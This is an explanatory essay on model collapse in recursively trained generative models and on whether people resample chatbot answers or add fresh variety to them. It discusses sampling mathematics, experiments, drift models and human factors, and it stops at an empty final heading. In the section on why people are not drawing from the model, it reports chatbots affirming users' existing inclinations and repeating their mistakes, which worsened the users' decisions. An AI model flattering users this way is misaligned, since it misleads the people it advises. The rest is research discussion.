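# Do people resample AI outputs or add fresh variance to them?

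## How training on model output narrows a model, and why people may differ

Generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, learn patterns from existing text or pictures and produce new material of the same kind. When researchers train each new model on the previous one's output over many rounds, the output loses variety and accuracy, and rare content disappears first. They call this model collapse. Some writers fear that as people adopt what they read in chatbots' answers, human opinion and knowledge will narrow in the same way. Others reply that people mix the answers with experience, identity, contrarianism and local knowledge before passing them on.

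If a million people ask the same chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat, they get roughly the same answer. Many of them then talk and write about the subject, and some of that writing ends up in the next chatbot's training data. People who merely repeat the answer are resampling, because their text draws only on what the model had already learned. A doctor who treats anaemia, or a man who grew up beside a slaughterhouse, may add something the chatbot did not supply. Such additions are fresh variance, meaning differences between people's contributions that do not derive from a model's output. A generation is one cycle of this process, from training a model, through people's use of it, to the text that trains its successor.

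### Why repeated sampling loses the rare cases

Suppose a survey asks people to rate eating meat from 0 (never wrong) to 100 (always wrong). The distribution of their views is how many people choose each number. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the views are. Its tails are the rare views at the edges. Sampling means drawing a limited number of answers from the full set.

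A finite sample can miss rare items. If one person in a hundred holds a view and a researcher draws 100 people at random, the chance of drawing nobody who holds it is 0.99 to the power of 100, about 37%. If the next sample is then drawn from the first instead of from the population, the missing view cannot return. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal told the magazine Communications of the ACM. The risk depends heavily on how rare the item was originally. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive 100 generations, but for a word with ten, the guaranteed probability is only about 10%.

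A bell curve narrows at a predictable rate when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. If you draw n numbers from a bell curve with variance V and fit a new curve using their mean and variance, the new curve's expected variance is V × (n − 1)/n. This is less than V because the fitted mean is at the center of the numbers drawn, so their squared distances from it are smaller, on average, than their squared distances from the true mean. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) derives this familiar result as the first step of a more general analysis. If you keep drawing n numbers from each new curve and refitting, the expected variance after k generations is V × ((n − 1)/n)^k. With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

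Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance. Suresh and colleagues show that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in each run still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage gains and losses produce a net loss. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. The average stays constant because a few runs have a very large variance, while the variance in a typical run shrinks.

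The direction of change is clearer here than its speed. The number of generations needed to lose a given share of the variance grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n, and with n = 10,000 the bell curve still has 99% of its variance after 100 generations. Language models train on trillions of words, so the loss would not be urgent if finite sampling were its only source.

### The original experiment

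The idea became widely known through an experiment on a small language model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block by another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this through a ninth generation and ran the whole process five times.

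The researchers measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on human-written Wikipedia text held out of training. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. In later generations trained only on model-written text, it rose again by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, it rose only slightly. The damage was also visible in the text the models produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

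Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose the tails of the data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies little. They attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, but a model may also lack the capacity to represent its data, and the training procedure may miss the best available fit. In the experiment, the text both narrowed and drifted. A growing share of it consisted of sequences that were likely under the first model, but a long tail of errors that the first model would never have produced also appeared.

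Two design choices complicate the result. The researchers generated text with beam search, which selects highly probable continuations and so favours common phrases even before any retraining. They also had every generation continue blocks from the original articles, so human text kept entering the process. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the experiment with ordinary random sampling and no human prompts. Perplexity on human text still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations, so the decline does not depend on beam search. The training text kept 59% of its rare words, whereas sampling loss alone would have left only 33%. Le thinks the likely reason is that every generation restarted from the same pretrained model, whose parameters still held many of the missing words.

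### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the harshest version of these experiments, each generation's text replaces all earlier data. On the web, by contrast, most old pages stay up while new ones arrive. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each new batch, error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference, because chains of models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

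The mathematics of a simpler case shows why keeping the data helps. In a chain of linear models (straight-line fits, possibly in many dimensions), each generation adds some noise of its own. Under replacement the noise passes on in full, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, generation i supplies only one part in i of the data. Its noise enters the squared error with a weight of 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. Turgeman and Tirer find a similar bound for the bell curve. If the pile starts with 100 real data points and nobody throws any away, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, however much generated data lands on top. Replacement leaves 37% after 100 generations. (If each batch also brings some fixed share of new real data, even a tiny one, the fit converges on the truth.)

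A bound on a model's error doesn't guarantee that the model will keep producing rare items. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model of human faces trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. Rare items remain in the accumulated data but make up a shrinking share of it.

It is harder to say whether a culture replaces old text or accumulates it than whether a training set does. Libraries keep old books, but a view that survives only in books nobody reads has no influence on what people write next.

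### What counts as collapse

Researchers had still not agreed on a definition of model collapse in 2026. In *Position*, the standard inventory, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use. The broadest counts any rise in error caused by synthetic data as collapse. Others require error to grow without limit, the variance to vanish, the tails of the distribution to disappear or invented content to appear. The choice of definition can change whether a result counts as collapse. One team trained an image generator on its own output, saw the error double by the fifth generation and then level off, and reported collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling-off in the same chart as evidence that collapse had not occurred.

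Schaeffer and colleagues (the lead author also worked on the accumulation study) think the popular picture of ruined models rests on the replacement assumption. They forecast that error will not explode but that some tails will be lost, though how many and how fast is unclear. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on languages and communities with little data, are much more worried, but they also call the definition of model collapse "still evolving" and expect narrow models sooner than gibberish. *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats the list of eight definitions without choosing one.

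Most of this dispute doesn't bear on the question about people, because it is largely about prediction error. The narrowing of human opinion corresponds to only two items on the list, vanishing variance and vanishing tails. The sceptics and the worried hold fairly similar views on the tails.

### From models to people

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, extended the worry to human knowledge. He defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information that people have access to and think worth seeking. He argues that language models tend to produce output near the centre of their training data, and that people search there first because the output is easy to get. Rare ideas drop out of view, and people who never encounter them conclude that they were worth little and stop looking. What these people write then helps to train the next model. Language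 models have no counterpart to this loss of interest, which could make the human case worse.

Older evidence suggests that people can behave like resamplers. Jarvis and colleagues point to research on iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's output. The languages become regular and easy to learn, but without outside intervention they can also lose distinctions that speakers once made.

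Peterson himself raises the main objection to the analogy, which is that people can choose their sources, whereas a model cannot choose its training data. Some people will go to extra trouble for rare knowledge if they think it will be worth the effort, and he built a simulation to find out when enough of them do. A voter also doesn't relearn everything from scratch each year from the latest text, and her memory may do for her what the pretrained parameters did in Le's experiment. People also observe the world directly. The doctor, for example, sees anaemic patients whatever answer the chatbot gave.

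Differences between learners may also help limit narrowing. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model did best at first, but four models did best over the whole run, and the group of 16 started badly and improved. A human population contains far more than 16 differently trained learners. The comparison with people is loose, because the study measured prediction rather than variety of opinion, and human text entered through the prompts in every round.

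Not every human contribution adds fresh variance. Gal observed that people discard a chatbot's worst output before they post the rest. This raises quality, but it adds no new views and can remove rare ones. Le tested the effect of selection with a simple word-prediction model trained on *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations, chains that kept a random half of the model's text retained 20% of the original rare words, compared with 2% for chains that kept the text most probable by the standard of human writing. Le also objects that theories of collapse take the supply of human text for granted, although the people who write it increasingly consult the models. If the doctor's remark about anaemia came from a chat with a model, it adds nothing from outside.

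*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the models that supply its data draw only on stable sources. By analogy, a person who takes every opinion from a chatbot does no lasting damage as long as enough other people keep giving that chatbot something new.

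### Contraction, floor and zero

"Narrowing" can mean a one-off contraction, a decline to a floor or a decline towards zero. Suppose views on the earlier scale for eating meat have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 points. If everyone reads the same answer and moves 30% of the way towards it, an uptake weight of 0.3, the standard deviation falls to 14.

If people then change no further, variety shrinks only once. Something similar happened when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of molecular shapes, replacing the training data with model output each generation. Error jumped in the first synthetic generation and barely changed afterwards.

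If people move closer to a common answer in every round but new experience also pushes them apart, the spread of their answers shrinks until the two effects balance. In Le's word-prediction chains, 10% fresh human text per generation was enough to stop the loss, and 49% of the rare words were still present at generation twelve. If nothing pushes people apart, the spread shrinks towards zero. At a 30% reduction per round, a spread of 20 points falls to 14 after one round, 9.8 after two, and less than one after ten. Le's chains without fresh text had 20% of their rare words left by generation twelve.

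A study that measures opinions before and after a single conversation with a chatbot would record the same drop, from 20 to 14, in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to follow people over repeated rounds and trace where new views come from. Even then, the height of the floor matters more than whether there is one, because narrowing that stopped at 19 points would be hard to notice, while narrowing that stopped at 2 would leave people close to unanimous.

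## What experience, identity, contrarianism and local knowledge add

The case against treating people as samplers has three premises: people already hold views before they read a chatbot's answer, they decide how far to believe it partly by where it came from, and they go on living in a world that the model does not observe. These premises imply that what a person says next is not a draw from the model, but they do not rule out human opinion narrowing as models do.

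### Why people are not drawing from the model

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered the full £97 all 20 times. The people who talked to it gave £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 for those without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The amount they had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave after it.

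The model's advice also shifted towards the person it was advising. The sums it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Each user may therefore get an answer bent towards their own view, rather than the same answer as everyone else.

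That preserves existing variety but doesn't add any. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes a survival-ranking task in which an assistant's advice repeated mistakes from the users' first rankings. The more of their mistakes it repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

People also hold on to their own judgment when the advice does differ. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that 69 participants in a forecasting experiment moved about 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people kept some weight on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate, and cites an earlier study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Holding on to their own judgment makes people less accurate, but it slows any convergence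 on the model's answer.

### From "not a draw" to "no narrowing"

In the earlier example, people who move 30% of the way towards a chatbot's answer about eating meat keep most of their prior views, yet their opinions still become more alike. Prior views slow this narrowing but don't add new differences to replace the ones that disappear.

What a person adds can offset the loss only if it doesn't come from the model, differs from what other people add, and reaches other people or the next model's training data.

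Variety in people's answers doesn't show that they reached them independently. Suppose a chatbot gives a million users a thousand different answers, and each user repeats the one they received. A survey would find plenty of disagreement, but all of it would come from the model.

People can also add the same thing independently. If the price of beef doubles, a million people may add, without any help from a chatbot, that meat is a waste of money. The average opinion moves, but the spread stays the same. People may also lean the same way as a model without consulting it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three language models with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. The pattern of human bias across different kinds of question before ChatGPT's launch closely matched that of the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though this figure is rough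 because it rests on only five categories. The models probably learned these biases from people.

The man who grew up beside a slaughterhouse may have an opinion that no model could supply and never mention it to anyone. A survey tomorrow would still count it, but it will be lost when he dies. Publishing it may not be enough for it to reach people either. *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, dismisses the fear that image generators will ruin their own training data, but ends with the worry that cheap, excellent work will become so abundant that new styles will be everywhere and almost nobody will pay attention to any of them.

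### Experience

People who have lived through something can supply details and arguments that models tend to leave out. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 short essays from New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The human writers' reasons were also more concrete and more specific to the topic.

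One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same case. Another wrote about the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs, and another about religious purification rituals. When the researchers asked the models for essays as varied as possible, only one of the five came up with each of those two ideas.

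Across all the debates, the models mostly missed arguments that few people made. When the five models were asked for variety, their pooled answers included 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. These figures probably overstate how varied people's arguments are in general, since editors invite contributors who will disagree with one another. They also don't separate what the writers had lived through from what they had read.

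Most people have no direct experience of most public questions. A woman who has spent ten years caring for a mother with dementia can add a lot to a chatbot's answer about care homes, but on interest rates or nuclear waste she has to rely on what she has read or heard. If she hears about them from a chatbot, nothing in her own life is likely to contradict what it says.

Experience is also a small sample, so it can miss rare events, just as a finite training set can. In a 2004 study, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues had people learn about gambles by trying them out, typically about fifteen times. The participants then chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their odds warranted. In a population of a million, a small minority will have met the rare case, but nearly everyone they talk to will have seen only the common one.

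### Identity

Every day for a year, a Jain family in Gujarat and a ranching family in Texas could read the same answer about eating meat and still disagree. Each has relatives, neighbours and leaders whose opinions matter more to it than a chatbot's. These loyalties can keep groups' views different even when everyone uses the same model.

This kind of separation can also help people find new things. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, review group problem-solving experiments. Fully connected groups quickly settled on the same solutions, while partly connected groups kept enough variety to reach complex innovations that the fully connected ones never produced. In four centuries of recorded professional Go games, the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, then declined as many small circles of players gave way to a few large ones.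 That shift was under way before any computer could beat the best professionals.

Within a group, the same loyalties can reduce variety. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had small groups of French students discuss President de Gaulle and Americans. The students already liked de Gaulle and liked him more afterwards, while their poor opinion of Americans got worse.

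When two groups each converge on their own view, identity can keep the variance of opinion high while the number of distinct views falls. If half of a population rates eating meat at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other half rates it at 90, the standard deviation is 40 points, even though the population holds only two opinions. Ratings spread evenly across the scale would have a standard deviation of about 29.

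Identity's contribution also depends on group members speaking for themselves, because models represent them poorly. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated "twins" of real people varied less than those people on 154 of 164 outputs. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) assigned each model 1,144 invented characters. On a personality questionnaire, all but one of the models gave answers that clustered more tightly than real people's, and adding more characters did not solve the problem. A Catholic who asks a chatbot for the Catholic case against factory farming will probably get less varied arguments than she would hear in her parish.

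### Contrarianism

Some people respond to a confident answer by looking for flaws in it, and occasionally they find one. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) suggests that people whose beliefs are far from the mainstream may bring rare insights to a collective discussion. A contrarian who looks for evidence against a chatbot's answer may find facts that were not in it, even if at first he only wanted to disagree.

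Disagreement alone, however, is not independence. The psychologist Richard Willis made this distinction in the 1960s when he separated people who ignore a group's opinion from people who oppose it. Someone who always takes the other side depends on the group as much as a conformist does, because anyone who knows the group's view can predict his. Suppose a chatbot rates eating meat at 40 on the scale from 0 to 100 and a contrarian answers 60. If the next version rates it at 60, he will say 40. His view differs from the model's each time and derives from it each time. (How much variety such people add overall depends on how many there are and how far they move.)

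Contrarians also tend to accept the question as posed and widen the range of opinion on it without raising new issues. If the chatbot treats eating meat as a matter of animal suffering, the contrarian replies that animals suffer less than people think, or that their suffering matters less. He has no particular reason to bring up injuries among slaughterhouse workers or the ownership of grazing land.

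Since the 1970s, media researchers have studied a similar effect called agenda-setting, in which a subject's prominence in the media influences how important the public thinks it is. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, applied the idea to language models. They asked 29 models for solutions to climate change and sorted the answers into 48 topics. This showed which topics gained or lost prominence during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. If models stop mentioning a topic altogether, a contrarian has no answer about it to oppose. The study also found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

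People can deliberately avoid AI's habits only if they notice them, and the word "delve" may be an example. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in nearly 1.3 million abstracts of scientific preprints. The frequency of "delve" began to fall in spring 2024, soon after researchers publicly identified it as a word ChatGPT uses unusually often. The frequency of "significant", which is also common in ChatGPT's writing but much less conspicuous, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using chatbots but avoided words that might reveal it.

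*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, instead attributes the decline to newer models, which produced the telltale words less often. The decline began before the next major model, GPT-4o, was released in May 2024, which favours Geng and Trotta's explanation for how it started. Newer models may well account for much of what followed. Either way, resistance did not undo the wider change in style, as the denser wording that arrived with chatbots remained in the conference papers after "delve" became less common.

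### Local knowledge

A farmer knows which corner of a field floods first, and a ward nurse knows which consultant will pick up the phone at night. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could gather this kind of knowledge, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. The makers of language models have much the same problem, because a model cannot learn from text what nobody has written down. What farmers know also differs from one to the next, because their fields flood in different places. Local knowledge therefore rates very highly on both independence and difference.

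Local knowledge is hard to pass on. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words. People also often have no reason to write down what they could. Acquiring this knowledge takes time too, and people have less reason to make the effort when a chatbot gives them a good enough answer.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give the example of a doctor working through a difficult diagnosis. The effort teaches her about one patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. If a chatbot settles the case, the patient may do just as well, but that addition to medical knowledge is lost. Kallel and El Louadi see a possible sign of this among programmers, who asked about a quarter fewer questions on the public forum Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledge that some of the reasoning may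 have moved to private chats. Other programmers cannot read those chats, so this would limit the spread of knowledge nearly as much as losing the reasoning altogether, although a company that trains on the chats might recover some of what they contain.

Chatbots could also make local knowledge easier to share. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a chatbot might help a doctor turn an unusual case into a publishable report, or a programmer turn a one-off fix into documentation. If enough people used chatbots this way, more local knowledge could reach the public even while each person did less work to acquire it.

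Models may not reflect local knowledge even after someone writes it down. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared claims in model outputs about country-specific topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages, and found that the claims matched the English articles more closely. A village historian who researches and writes up local history in a language with few online readers may still have little effect on what a chatbot tells the village's children.

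### Clean data and dependent people

All of this assumes that people still have something of their own to contribute. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, are not sure how long that will last. They accept that the standard remedies for model collapse, which are to keep data from before chatbots, filter out synthetic text and pay people for new writing, can keep a training set clean. But they argue that clean data cannot restore the independence of people whose behaviour models have already shaped.

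Suppose an AI company pays 1,000 people to write essays about eating meat, by hand, in a room without phones. Every essay would pass a perfect filter for synthetic text. But if half of the writers got their main argument from a chatbot last month, training on the essays feeds those arguments back into a model. The fresh fraction, the share of training text that people wrote from their own contact with the world, is then well below the share that people wrote.

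The argument is strongest against paying for new writing. It is weaker against keeping old books, since nobody who wrote before chatbots existed could have taken an argument from a chatbot. A rare view in an old book remains independent, and a model that learns it can pass it on. But an archive contains nothing about what has happened since, so it can't show what people would now think about a new disease or a new kind of work if they had thought about it without a model.

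Nobody yet knows how common AI delegation is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define it as basing a consequential decision on a model's recommendation, interpretation or framing with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking for background information does not count. They concede that most existing studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI for consequential decisions.

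Spiro looked for this kind of influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than could be explained by both moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence of independence, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The later forecasts also dated from shortly after the start of February 2023, so the forecasters could not have consulted GPT-4o, one of the models in the comparison, which did not exist until the following year.

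### Were people ever independent?

One reply is that human views were never independent. Children learned from the same schoolbooks, their parents read the same few newspapers, and later people typed the same questions into the same search engine. *Model Collapse Won't Happen* makes a similar point about pictures, arguing that the internet never had any "natural" media because people had already posed, filtered, retouched and selected so much of it. Even Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno grant that the printing press had its own loop, in which print influenced what people thought, which in turn influenced what was worth printing.

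Kallel and El Louadi add that people have raised alarms like this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and print, the telephone and the internet each caused similar fears. They think this record should lower confidence in the latest warning, though it cannot prove the warning false.

The reply is right that we should compare what chatbot users read with what they would have read instead, not compare the users with people who have never read a newspaper. Wright and colleagues come close to making this comparison. They collected 70 million claims from the responses of 27 models on 155 topics and measured how varied the claims were. Every model's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 Google results, although the models had become substantially more varied over three years.

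So moving from search to chatbots probably narrows the range of material offered to people. The effect on readers may be smaller than the comparison implies, because hardly anyone reads 40 results, and people who search for the same thing often click on the same few pages.

### What would make AI different

Chatbots are more than another common source only if they resemble one another more than earlier sources did, and there is good evidence that they do. In Spiro's study, the errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In Kim and colleagues' study, five models from five different companies converged on one view of cleanliness. A reader who disliked one newspaper could buy another with the opposite politics, but someone who switches chatbots may get much the same answer. Peter and colleagues argue that search engines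 and social media had dispersed the power over public attention that mass media once held, and that a few dominant models could concentrate it again.

People would also have to adopt a model's conclusions, not just its facts. Kallel and El Louadi argue that earlier technologies mostly stored and transmitted the products of thought, whereas AI can draw inferences for people. Two people who read the same encyclopaedia entry on cattle farming can reach opposite conclusions about eating meat because they interpret it through different experiences. If a chatbot also supplies the conclusion, those experiences have less chance to affect what they think.

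Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which works against this, but perhaps only in part. Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, biography and tone and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. The models' supporting reasons were still more repetitive than those of human writers who shared a main argument. Users might therefore keep their own conclusions but come to defend them with the same reasons as each other. Researchers who surveyed people only on whether eating meat is wrong would miss this narrowing.

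People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know even though both rest on shared evidence. Someone who reads an argument in a newspaper and then hears it from a chatbot trained on that newspaper may think an independent source has confirmed it. Newspaper readers could make the same mistake when two papers printed the same agency report, but a model trained on much of the public web overlaps with far more of what its users have read.

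How much this matters depends on uptake, which is the least certain part. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno predict that behaviour will converge most where a few providers dominate, their advice is similar and users have little access to other expertise. They expect less convergence where people can contest the advice or keep strong sources of their own. Chatbots could also influence opinion about as much as print did, but within years rather than generations, and mostly in conversations that nobody else sees.

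The premise about prior views may also become less true over time. The participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment were 39 on average, so most had formed views about money and charity long before they could ask a chatbot. Children who grow up with chatbots may get their first opinion on many subjects from one. Earlier generations often got theirs from schoolbooks, but those differed between countries such as France and China.

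## Mathematical models: how much new variation stops the narrowing

People add something of their own to what a chatbot tells them, but copying removes some variety in every generation, so whether variety shrinks depends on how much is added and how much is lost. Estimates of how much new variation is needed differ widely between mathematical models. In one, ten new items per generation preserve nearly all of a population's variety, however large the population is. In another, people have to replace more than a quarter of the population's items every generation. The estimates differ mainly because the models assume different causes of loss.

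### Drift and migrants

Geneticists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population of fixed size replaces itself every generation, and each new member copies the gene variant of a random member of the previous generation. No variant is better than any other. Some variants happen to leave no copies, and geneticists call this random loss drift. In a finite population, one variant eventually takes over completely. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that the same basic idea applies to language models, with words in place of gene variants.

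Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that the match is exact if each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. Variety here is measured by heterozygosity (H), the chance that two random draws from the population differ. If a share pᵢ of people hold view i, then H = 1 − Σpᵢ². When each generation is a sample of size n, H is multiplied on average by (1 − 1/n) per generation, as is the variance of the refitted bell curve. If a million people each copied a random person's opinion about eating meat, they would lose about a millionth of their variety per generation.

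Migrants can offset even this small loss. Suppose each generation's sample contains n copied items and m items from an outside source that never changes. Variety then settles at

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the variety of the source. When m is much smaller than n, the formula reduces to roughly H* × 2m/(2m + 1), and n drops out. One outside item per generation keeps two thirds of the source's variety and ten keep 95%, whether the copied sample contains a thousand items or a billion. A larger sample drifts more slowly, so the same few migrants have longer to build up. Conservation geneticists have a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation.

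This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because heterozygosity (H) depends very little on rare views. Suppose each of ten common views is held by 9% of people, and each of a hundred rare views by 0.1%. H is then 0.92. If all the rare views vanished and each common view grew to 10%, H would fall only to 0.90, although 100 of the 110 views had gone.

Protecting a particular rare view takes far more outside material. The probability that an item with frequency p appears at least once among m outside items is about 1 − e^(−mp). If one person in 10,000 holds a view, a batch of 10,000 outside items has only a 63% chance of including it, and the next round of sampling may lose it again. Gilestro also found that outside material protects only the subjects it covers. In a simulation with 1,000 items in ten topics, a fixed amount of real data saved about half of one topic's rare items when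 all of it went to that topic, but only 7% when it was spread across all ten. By analogy, new human writing about football does not help preserve rare views on eating meat.

### Fresh text as migration

Le applies the idea of migration to text that people write. Let q be the share of some set of words or facts that one generation of the training text contains. The share in the next generation is

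q′ = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q.

Here φ is the probability that fresh human text supplies an item by itself. If it doesn't, the item can still survive from the previous generation, provided that copying preserves it, with probability σ, and that it is still true. The probability that it has stopped being true is u. In a fixed world u is zero, and q settles at φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ). Without fresh text, φ is zero and q declines towards zero unless copying is perfect. With any fresh text at all, q has a floor. (Le later lets people choose whether to find things out for themselves, which makes φ depend on the model.)

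φ differs from the fresh fraction. In Le's experiments with *On the Origin of Species*, when 10% of the text was fresh, that portion alone supplied 15% of the rare words, and when 50% was fresh, it supplied 60%. The shares of rare words are higher because the first few pages of a book already contain many of its moderately rare words, and later pages repeat them.

The main experiments used a word trigram model, which predicts each word largely from the two before it. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some from Darwin and the rest from the previous model. Le counted words outside the 1,000 most frequent as rare, and followed each chain for twelve generations. A second set of experiments used OPT-125m, the language model in the original collapse study, and ran for ten generations on Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of the starting text's rare words still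 present at the end.

| Fresh share of each generation's text | Rare words from the fresh text alone (Darwin) | Trigram model, generation 12 (Darwin) | OPT-125m, generation 10 (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In the trigram chains, the first 10% of fresh text makes the most difference. It directly supplies only 15% of the rare words, but the chain ends up with 49% because words that arrived in earlier generations survive several rounds of copying. Putting those two figures into the formula gives a σ of about 0.82. Half the rare words are still lost, which is consistent with how seldom they appear in fresh text. A word that occurs once in 30,000 words has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 3,000 fresh ones.

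Le forecast the trigram results with a drift simulation instead of the formula. The simulation drew words at random from the previous generation's counts, added the fresh sentences, and had no adjustable settings. Its forecasts for generation twelve were off by at most 0.007, both for Darwin and for parallel chains trained on *Moby-Dick*. An earlier version of the formula, which used a single fixed rate of loss, was off by as much as 0.17 during the run. A fixed rate cannot be right because a word's chance of surviving depends on how many copies of it are in the text, and fresh text changes that number.

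Drift predicts the results for OPT-125m less accurately. Without fresh text, the model kept far more rare words than drift predicts, probably because of what it retained from pretraining. At the first copy, though, it lost slightly more than predicted, keeping 0.75 instead of 0.78. With 30% and 50% fresh text, the predictions were within 0.01 and 0.04 of the final levels, respectively.

A learner can also lose variety much faster than drift predicts. When Le trained a small model from scratch to write letter by letter, it misspelled most of the rare words in its first generation and kept only 4% of them by the sixth. With 30% fresh text, it kept 41%. Gilestro found that networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Trained only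 on its own output, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. It needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty, twice the share needed by a learner that copies exactly.

People don't copy exactly either, and unlike OPT-125m in these chains, they don't return to the same starting point every generation. Le tested the effect of memory by inventing 2,000 people, giving each a home city, and generating text that mentioned some of them hundreds of times and others about once. When 30% of the text was fresh and the home cities never changed, models that restarted from the pretrained version each generation got 19% of the cities right. Models that kept what they had learned in earlier generations and added to it got 65% right, more than the 55% for models that restarted each generation but trained on entirely fresh text.

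Memory did not help in every test. On abstracts of recent research papers, again with 30% fresh text, models that carried their learning forward became worse at predicting rare words than models that restarted, and they kept getting worse while the others levelled off. Le attributes this to forgetting, as new training overwrites old. A person who reads a lot of chatbot text may always remember the slaughterhouse next door but lose the less common words and arguments she once used about it.

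### What learners bring to the chain

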